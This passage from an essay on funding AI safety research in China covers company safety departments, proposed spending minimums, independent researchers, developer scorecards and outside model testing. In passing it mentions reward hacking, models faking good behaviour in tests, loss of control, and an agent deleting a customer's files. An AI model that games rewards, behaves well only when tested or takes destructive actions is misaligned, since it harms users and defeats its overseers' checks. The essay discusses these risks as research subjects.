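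Companies also do safety work without announcing a new department. Concordia AI has covered DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, limits on the help Kimi models give cyberattackers, and the staged release of the GLM-5.3 model. Teams that mainly build products may do some of this work, and a count of safety staff would then miss it.

In July, before ByteDance's announcement, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gave a less encouraging account of the industry. After visiting the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin reported that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a regulatory requirement rather than a research priority of their own, and that their plans largely left out loss of control. Several people argued that American chip controls make this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will use less of it for testing.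 That may be true, but Chinese companies want the controls lifted anyway, so they would be likely to say it.

Seed gave a commercial reason for its new department, writing that safety will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. A company with this motive will pay to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files, and the same research may help prevent more dangerous behaviour. But the company has less reason to study a problem that would appear only in models it does not yet sell. In its monitoring for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect if companies decided what to fund, because they already face complaints about misuse.

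Company money and state money are also getting harder to tell apart. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that central and local governments want shares in other AI start-ups. A state shareholder could press a company to do more research on keeping AI under human control, but it could equally want faster growth.

### Should companies have to spend a minimum?

Some Chinese experts have proposed minimum funding levels for AI safety research, which Concordia's 2024 report lists among the subjects they had recently discussed. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council, co-wrote a 2024 article in Science with Yoshua Bengio and others. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

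Spending a third of AI research budgets on safety would be a very large change. Suppose a Chinese company spends 6 billion yuan a year on AI research and employs ten safety researchers at a total cost of 2 million yuan each. Those researchers cost 20 million yuan, or about 0.3 per cent of the budget. Even if computing costs raised that tenfold, it would be just over 3 per cent. A third would be 2 billion yuan a year, 200 times what a donor would have to commit to count as funding AI risk research at scale.

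The proposal asks companies and governments to pay, so it does not need philanthropists. Its weakness is that somebody would have to define safety spending. If a Chinese rule used the word anquan, which means both "safety" and "security", a company could fill much of its quota with cybersecurity and filters for political content, which it already has to pay for. A narrower definition would help, but the company would still choose the projects and could give all the money to its own staff.

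### The case against needing donors

A Chinese donor could reasonably decide that AI risk research does not need charity. Concordia's latest monthly count is almost four times the average of early 2024, and no large Chinese donor is known to have helped. The state can fund a laboratory for decades. Companies have computing power and unreleased models that few donors could provide. A university post also gives a young scientist more security than a nonprofit whose donor may lose interest or go bankrupt, as Sam Bankman-Fried did.

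Many people in China may also think that funding AI risk research is not a donor's job. None of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them when AI Frontiers wrote about them. Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution suggests that companies and officials regard safety standards as the government's business, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. A founder could feel the same way about paying for research on a danger that the government has said it will handle.

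This is a good argument about ordinary experiments on models. A professor at Tsinghua who wants to study why models fake good behaviour in tests can get a salary, students and probably a grant without a private donor. A donation would let the professor do more, but the work would happen anyway.

It is less convincing for work that officials and companies have little reason to fund. A donor can pay someone to check a company's claims, or to spend two years on an idea that may fail. Western donors used such grants to build much of the nonprofit sector. Whether Chinese donors could do the same depends on why each kind of work is missing.

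### Jobs outside institutions

Very few people in China seem to work full-time on AI risk outside a university, company or state laboratory, as both Labenz and Nick Corvino have reported. Concordia is the main exception.

Independent posts matter because professors have to teach and publish, and company employees have to help with the next model. Someone with an independent post can spend a month talking to officials or writing a guide that no journal would print. Kristy Loke, who contributed to Graylin and colleagues' report, studies China's AI governance as a research fellow at MATS, an American programme. A Chinese donor could create the same sort of position.

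The shortage is due in large part to a lack of money. Assuming each researcher costs 400,000 yuan a year, a gift of 10 million yuan would support five researchers for five years. ByteDance would pay more, but some people would accept less for the freedom to choose their own work. The donor could avoid registering a charity by starting with a company or asking a university to host the researchers.

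### Criticism of developers

Much of the public criticism of Chinese AI companies over catastrophic risk comes from abroad. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, examined 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese developers. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them (3.6 per cent) and found no safety disclosure for 813, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately, and many releases are minor variants of an earlier model, so the percentage may make their record look worse than it is. According to The Cognitive Revolution, five out of ten companies publish safety evaluations. Both figures can be right, because a company counts towards the five if it publishes results for just one model.

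A Chinese organisation could have done the same research. SemiAnalysis needed people who could read Chinese and find hundreds of release notes, but it did not need a laboratory. Concordia already publishes its safety scores in Chinese and English, and Labenz saw no sign that this had caused it trouble. So factual criticism seems possible in China, at least when it also covers foreign models and does not attack the government.

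Even with a generous grant, AI safety researchers in China are unlikely to campaign against companies, for example by accusing Alibaba of recklessness in a newspaper. A professor who has published extensively on AI safety told Labenz that *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about runaway AI, was "too political" to read. University researchers may also want chips from those companies, or jobs there for their students.

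More money would therefore probably produce more scorecards but not many more campaigns. A yearly scorecard showing which companies test their models, and for what, might cost a donor 1 or 2 million yuan. The donor would also have to accept that a friend's company might appear near the bottom, which could matter more than the cost in a small circle of technology founders.

### Tests that developers do not commission

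China has a little independent testing of AI models. The newsletter ChinAI reported that companies can register to have their models evaluated under CAICT's scheme. This is useful, but a company with a dangerous model may not register. Regulators also review AI services before approving them, but they focus mainly on content. The joint tests by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are closer to the independent testing China lacks, because the testers chose both the risks and the models.

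Concordia has continued this work. In August 2026 it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. An outside group can find problems that a developer might prefer not to publicize. But Concordia has to test many models for several kinds of risk, and each new release adds to the work. Thorough tests for biological weapons risk need experts in the field, and tests of agents can take a lot of computing power.

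Open models make independent risk testing cheaper in China than in America. Anyone can download an open model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and test it without asking the developer. A university group with 10 million yuan could rent chips, hire a biologist and examine a new Chinese model every few weeks. The main obstacles for such a group are probably money and the scarcity of good chips.

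Donors can pay for safety tests, but they cannot force developers to hand over models before release. Once an open model is released, criminals can download it as soon as testers can. SemiAnalysis found safety results published at or before launch for only nine of the 857 releases. ByteDance's new department has promised to seek independent testing and to work with universities, so it may soon give testers early access voluntarily. If ByteDance pays the testers, though, they will have less freedom to choose which questions to study.

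### Early ideas without academic standing

It is hardest to show that China lacks early ideas, because an unfunded idea usually produces no paper. Eligibility rules give some reason to think it does. The national AI programme requires a doctorate or senior title, and the Tencent prizes require similar credentials. Caixin also reported that AI research is more concentrated on fashionable subjects in mainland China than in the United States. That finding covers all AI research, but there is no obvious reason why safety should be different.

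Labenz found that many of the papers closely resemble earlier Western work. This may be good science, since one laboratory's results need checking in another, but it also suggests that people take up a subject once foreigners have made it respectable. One project he saw in Shanghai fits that pattern less well, because he thought the researchers had reached their idea independently of a very similar American project. They were working with a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each question to a few of its many parts, and they wanted to confine dangerous knowledge to certain parts that a company could then switch off.

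Labenz also looked for an approach to alignment based on Chinese philosophy. A Confucian version might train an AI to develop good character by studying a long moral tradition, instead of just obeying a set of rules. He asked repeatedly and found nobody working on it. One professor called it an interesting idea, but said they were all engineers and none had really studied philosophy.

Lack of money is only part of the reason engineers and philosophers rarely work together on AI risk. The extra tax deduction for companies excludes the humanities, so a joint project would have trouble finding a sponsor. But the field also recruits from computer science departments, and at present nobody has a reason to introduce engineers to philosophers. A few hundred thousand yuan would pay for a year's trial of such a project. A ministry would hesitate to fund it because the result might be useless, so the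 natural person to ask is a donor who doesn't have to justify the grant to anyone.
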